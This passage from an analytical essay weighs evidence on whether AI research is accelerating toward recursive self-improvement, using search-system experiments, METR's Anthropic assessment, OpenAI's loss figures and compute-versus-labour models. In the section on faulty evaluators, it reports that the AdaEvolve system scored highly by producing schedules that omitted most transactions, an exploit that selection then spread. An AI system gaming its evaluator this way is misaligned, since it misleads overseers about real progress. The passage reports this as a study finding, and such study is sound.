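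No single way of dividing the proposals among runs was best. On a task that schedules requests to language models, with about 800 proposals in total, the EvoX system did best with 4 runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. If the runs are simultaneous, the 36-run plan finishes in about a ninth of the time. But the choice hardly mattered on this task, since one full run of EvoX scored 26.254 on average and the best of forty scored 26.256. On the Heilbronn problem, the best of forty was 19 per cent better than a single run. Running forty copies of the same searcher can therefore help a lot or hardly at all, and Oved and colleagues found no way to predict the best division without first running the experiments.

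### When the evaluator is wrong

In the same experiments, one task was to order the transactions in three database workloads, each with 100 transactions, so that they finish as early as possible. The score was $10^6/(1+t)$, where $t$ is the finishing time. A system called AdaEvolve produced a program that scored 21,277, more than four times any other score, by scheduling one transaction from each workload and leaving out the other 297. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared.

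Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs found this trick, so someone who ran the system once would probably have missed it. Selection then spread it, and in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. When Oved and colleagues later required complete schedules, AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling on this task fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

Such errors make a query count misleading. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is a real improvement and one in 100 is wrongly scored as an improvement. The first apparent success comes after about 91 tests on average, but it is real only one time in eleven. Someone who trusted the evaluator would think the search was eleven times as fast as it is. Later tests may be even less useful, because the system is refining a false improvement. The lower bounds still hold for the objective that the evaluator measures, but that objective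 may be much easier to optimize than the one people care about.

Noise in the scores does similar damage without any trick. Gideoni and colleagues had three systems design agents for mathematics competitions, testing about 50 to 90 designs each. Luck decided which designs scored best, so the winners lost more than 10 points of accuracy on new problems. All of them did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Reducing the standard deviation of each score to half a point would have made the tests over 20 times as expensive, but retesting only the most promising designs gave a reliable winner at much lower cost.

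A survey by Chen and colleagues ranks four kinds of evaluator, from the strongest self-improvement to the weakest: formal checks, running the code, AI models trained or prompted to act as judges, and a model's own judgement. They call the link between an evaluator's reliability and the strength of self-improvement a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both use evaluators of the two most reliable kinds. For the least reliable kind, the survey cites an experiment in which models criticised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models started making progress again after a single outside check in the third round.

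Problems with a proof checker or a test suite also tend to be quick to test, so part of their advantage could come from running more tests. A reliable evaluator isn't enough by itself to sustain improvement. Chen and colleagues describe a model that learned programming from a correct pass-or-fail signal, improved for a while and then collapsed, sometimes to almost no correct answers.

### Whether the next search will be as easy

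Researchers chose these problems partly because they suit this kind of search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best with a quick evaluator, a score that registers partial progress, and a program skeleton in which only one part has to change. A needle function doesn't register partial progress. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

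This preparation can matter more than the search. Gideoni and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound on one of their nine problems from 0.3523 to 0.3521. All three of their methods also reached 0.3521. They then rewrote the problem so that it covered more functions and was easier to optimise, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. On another problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best known answer in all three runs when its instructions included an expert's hints, but in only one of three without them.

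The trials therefore show that today's language models can exploit structure in some AI design problems, at least after people have prepared the problems. For recursive self-improvement, the next generation's problems must also have such structure, and the AI would have to prepare them itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results with newer models show that an improvement found with one model also helps another, but the next improvement could still take far more tests to find.

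A direct test would restart the search from each improved system, retrain the underlying model as well, and count how many evaluations each further gain takes. No published experiment seems to have done this over several generations. Zhang and colleagues left retraining to future work because it takes so much computation.

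## What the records of AI research show

AI companies have searched for better designs for years, and their records show how fast the designs have improved. If the search were blind, the companies would have had to keep multiplying their effort to maintain the same pace. Checking this requires figures for both progress and effort, and the companies have published much more about progress.

### When ideas get harder to find

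Thorstad collects evidence that research in most fields gets harder over time. In the 1950s, the US drug regulator approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, it approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

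His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years. He cites a review by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace by using far more labour and capital.

Thorstad concludes that self-improving AI would probably slow down too. But the same figures imply very high returns to research. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so $r$ was about 5. Blind search almost never has an $r$ above 1, so chip designers must have exploited a great deal of structure.

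An $r$ of 5 is also far above the value of 1 that self-improvement needs to accelerate on fixed hardware. Chip progress didn't accelerate, because people did the research, and doubling a chip's capacity doesn't double the number of engineers. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without ruling out an intelligence explosion, as long as they get harder more slowly than the searcher improves. The drug figures don't allow the same calculation, because they count approvals, not how much each drug improved on earlier ones.

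### Returns to research on AI software

AI software could have much lower returns than chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual way to estimate them:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}.$$

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. To measure a year's gain, a company can train a new model and work out how much compute last year's algorithms would have needed to match it.

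This method can overstate $r$, because some techniques help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains one model with $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations in 2025 and another with $3\times10^{25}$ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the second model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new algorithms with only $10^{25}$ operations, the old ones would need $2.5\times10^{25}$ to match the result, so the gain would be only 2.5 times. The smaller gain is the relevant one because the acceleration condition assumes fixed hardware.

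Measured in doublings, the gain falls from about 1.7 to 1.3, which lowers the estimate of $r$ by 24 per cent. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and no longer predict acceleration. Davidson thinks the real bias is probably small, because companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. The bias is much larger if years pass between the discovery and the measurement. In another of his hypothetical cases, a technique looks four times as efficient after a thousandfold increase in compute, but would have been only 1.1 times as efficient at the original scale.

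Real measurements of efficiency also depend on scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) represents each year from 2019 to 2025 by a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to $10^{19}$ operations each. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different data, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, better data had reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes had reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

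If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 88 per cent a year. That implies an $r$ above 1 only if cumulative research effort grew by less than 88 per cent a year. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies. If they are true, $r$ would be above 1 even if effort had grown almost tenfold a year. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

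The 44-fold figure may be too low for today's largest models, because training runs of $10^{19}$ operations are too small to show the benefit of techniques that help only at large scale. It may also overstate what an AI could achieve by research alone, since some of the gain from data came from collecting more of the web. Data was the largest source of past gains in these experiments. As noted earlier, small experiments are least reliable when developers change the training data, so improvements to data may be among those that take the most compute to test.

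### How much faster researchers work

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality. According to The Decoder, the median respondent in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model had raised their output fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower.

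Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that eight times as much code still implies that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, and he noted that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

A common economic model explains why the gain is so much smaller than eightfold. In it, output is proportional to each input raised to some power, and the powers add up to 1. If coding has a power of one third and researchers' other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by $8^{1/3} = 2$. With a power of one half, it multiplies output by about 2.8.

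In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI tools had made them a median of three times as fast, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated the multiple for value at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt that the effects are this large.

Progress doesn't necessarily speed up when researchers work faster. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it found no significant speed-up in its progress, though in November its chief put more emphasis on AI's contribution.

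### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team examined performance data for released and unreleased models and records of training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace.

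The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

| Measure | Increase |
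|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Anthropic employees' median estimate of their own output with Mythos Preview | 4 times |
| Speed of work with AI tools, METR survey | 3 times |
| Value of work with AI tools, METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Pace of Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks | About 2 times |

These rows measure different things for different groups of people, but the increase is smaller for measures closer to the final result. Benchmarks can also exaggerate that result. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems mentioned earlier.

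Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

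The public evidence also fits a different explanation. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. This was about when companies introduced reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's showed none. The pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled only in late 2025.

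Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody credited the 2024 speed-up to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. Nostalgebraist asks why the same change in training, made a year later, could not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It would also explain why OpenAI's pace stayed roughly constant after its speed-up. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps getting stronger, Anthropic's pace should continue to rise.

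### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use this loss, which he called log-perplexity, to compare models and set shared safety standards.

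According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 reportedly began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He also thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

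*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months instead of more than three years.

This is surprising if the scaling law described earlier holds. Under that law, each tenfold increase in parameters and data removes a fixed fraction of the loss that more scale can still remove, so steady growth in compute should bring smaller reductions each year. A sharp acceleration would require faster growth in compute or better methods.

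But the slow progress before 2026 was uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The earlier step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had reduced it by 0.08, equal to six months of progress at the 2026 pace. The factor of seven therefore compares a rapid fall with a period when the loss hardly changed for most of the time.

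In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a simple cause for both the standstill and the rapid fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while its researchers kept developing improvements. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and also use the extra compute by then available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. Gw doesn't claim this explanation is certainly right, but thinks other explanations should have to do better.

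Measurement error could also explain part of the curve's shape. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which divides text into the pieces a model predicts, and that the figures may not correct for this. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. Toby Ord, whose work on growth equations appeared earlier, worries that the sudden bend is an artefact, though the blog doubts that it is.

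### Progress that loss does not measure

A model can improve greatly without any change in its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve and makes the general point that loss does not depend on this later stage of training.

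Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the best capability score, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' private models.

OpenAI's researchers found large gains in reinforcement learning while pretraining hardly improved, so the standstill in the company's loss doesn't show that they had run out of good ideas. A record of one part of AI design can look like the late stage of a blind search, with long waits between improvements, even if the whole search is going well.

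The capability indices did not accelerate as sharply in 2026 as the improvement in loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output to work on a problem, so a better predictor may not gain as much in final ability. An estimate of $r$ should therefore not treat a sevenfold acceleration in loss as if AI had become seven times as fast at research.

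### Why a fast year says little about returns

A single jump in research effort speeds up progress even without feedback to sustain it. Suppose cumulative effort doubles every year until AI makes researchers ten times as productive, and effort then keeps growing at its old rate from this higher level. In the first year after the jump, cumulative effort grows 11-fold instead of twofold. That is 3.5 doublings instead of one, so progress is 3.5 times as fast as before. It is 1.5 times as fast in the second year and 1.2 times as fast in the third.

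These ratios are the same for every value of $r$, because $r$ multiplies both the old pace and the new one. Even a search with very poor returns would progress impressively in its first year. The same would happen if a company tested a backlog of ideas all at once. To sustain the faster pace, AI's contribution has to keep growing.

Cotra argues that faster research at Anthropic uses up the easy improvements sooner, while hiring does not speed up to match, so AI has to multiply researchers' work by more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. She still thinks the process could compound extremely fast, because each improvement in AI can increase that multiplier. A naive extrapolation, she writes, implies superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, the multiplier would have to grow fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which one year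 of records cannot establish.

Those who argue for a slowdown have no firm evidence of one either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But METR looked only about a year ahead. In the earlier example with 40 separate choices, an observer would also have seen no sign of the end after 30 tests.

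### Whether compute limits the experiments

In 2025 the dispute between Forethought and the sceptics over compute for experiments was largely about principles. METR's figures now allow a rough estimate of the labour the observed progress would require.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If software contributed between half and two thirds of earlier progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

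Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes it is proportional to the square root of each, so speeding it up 2 to 3 times with no extra compute takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. She raises this to perhaps tenfold to allow for the easy improvements already used up. Anthropic employees informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models, which is close to her estimate, though their self-reports may be too high.

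Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would have increased its compute for experiments, because a company has good reason to buy more compute for testing when AI makes its researchers more productive. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate input.

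Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is labour and $C$ is compute for research. Tripling labour alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both makes it three times as fast. After accounting for the likely growth in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80 per cent. He adds that the conclusion does not depend on this exact formula.

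The two calculations differ mainly on how much compute grew. They make nearly the same assumption about how well labour can replace compute, and neither measures it, though it matters a great deal for what happens next. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in both formulas and lower when the replacement is poorer. The table shows how much faster software progress becomes when only labour increases, if labour and compute start out equally important.

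| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times as fast | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

In the first two rows, ten times the labour gives roughly the speed-up that Cotra infers. If the elasticity were 0.5, no amount of labour could make software progress 2.5 times as fast without more compute. So if METR is right that AI labour caused most of the acceleration, compute is a less severe bottleneck than in the last row.

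If Tadepalli is right, the evidence is much weaker. When labour and compute both triple, progress triples at every elasticity in the table, so a company that expands them together learns nothing about how well one can replace the other. A useful test would give some research teams much more AI labour but no more compute. Until someone publishes such a comparison, an elasticity of 0.67 remains plausible. At that elasticity, unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress at most fourfold without more hardware.

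All these formulas also leave out how well researchers choose their experiments. A company that improves its models twice as fast may be running twice as many useful tests or learning twice as much from each. Both appear as more "labour", although running more tests uses more compute and choosing better ones can save it.

### Choosing what to test

Deciding which test to run next is the skill that matters most for query complexity. Chen and colleagues describe the choice of research direction as the bottleneck that keeps people involved, even though Claude reportedly wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026. Writing the code for an experiment is now much quicker, but a badly chosen experiment uses as much compute as a good one.

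If people still choose the research direction, the time they spend deciding also limits the overall speed. Suppose a project takes ten days, one of which the researchers spend deciding what to test. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 days, about five times as fast as before. Even if AI did the other nine days of work instantly, the project would be only ten times as fast.

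Chen and colleagues divide the choice of direction into two problems. The first is judging whether an idea works, which is easier with a reliable evaluator. The second is deciding what is worth evaluating. In query complexity terms, the first is searching a given landscape, and the second is choosing which landscape to search and what its score should measure. OpenAI's shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning was a decision of the second kind, and better tuning of pretraining would not have led to it.

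The evidence on current models mostly concerns the first problem. In the experiments described earlier, OpenAI's o3 could not pick the better of two research ideas more often than chance, but other models ranked changes to training methods well when they had records of similar experiments. Because those tests supplied the options and a fixed measure of success, they do not show whether a model would have thought of the best option itself or noticed if the measure was wrong.

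Research systems that choose their own hypotheses still have trouble with this wider task. Chen and colleagues report that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. They also cite work on "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next but it accumulates no knowledge of how to do research. Such a system can keep finding better designs without getting better at searching. Chen and colleagues know of no paper in their survey that measures whether a system can carry its research methods over when the problem changes.
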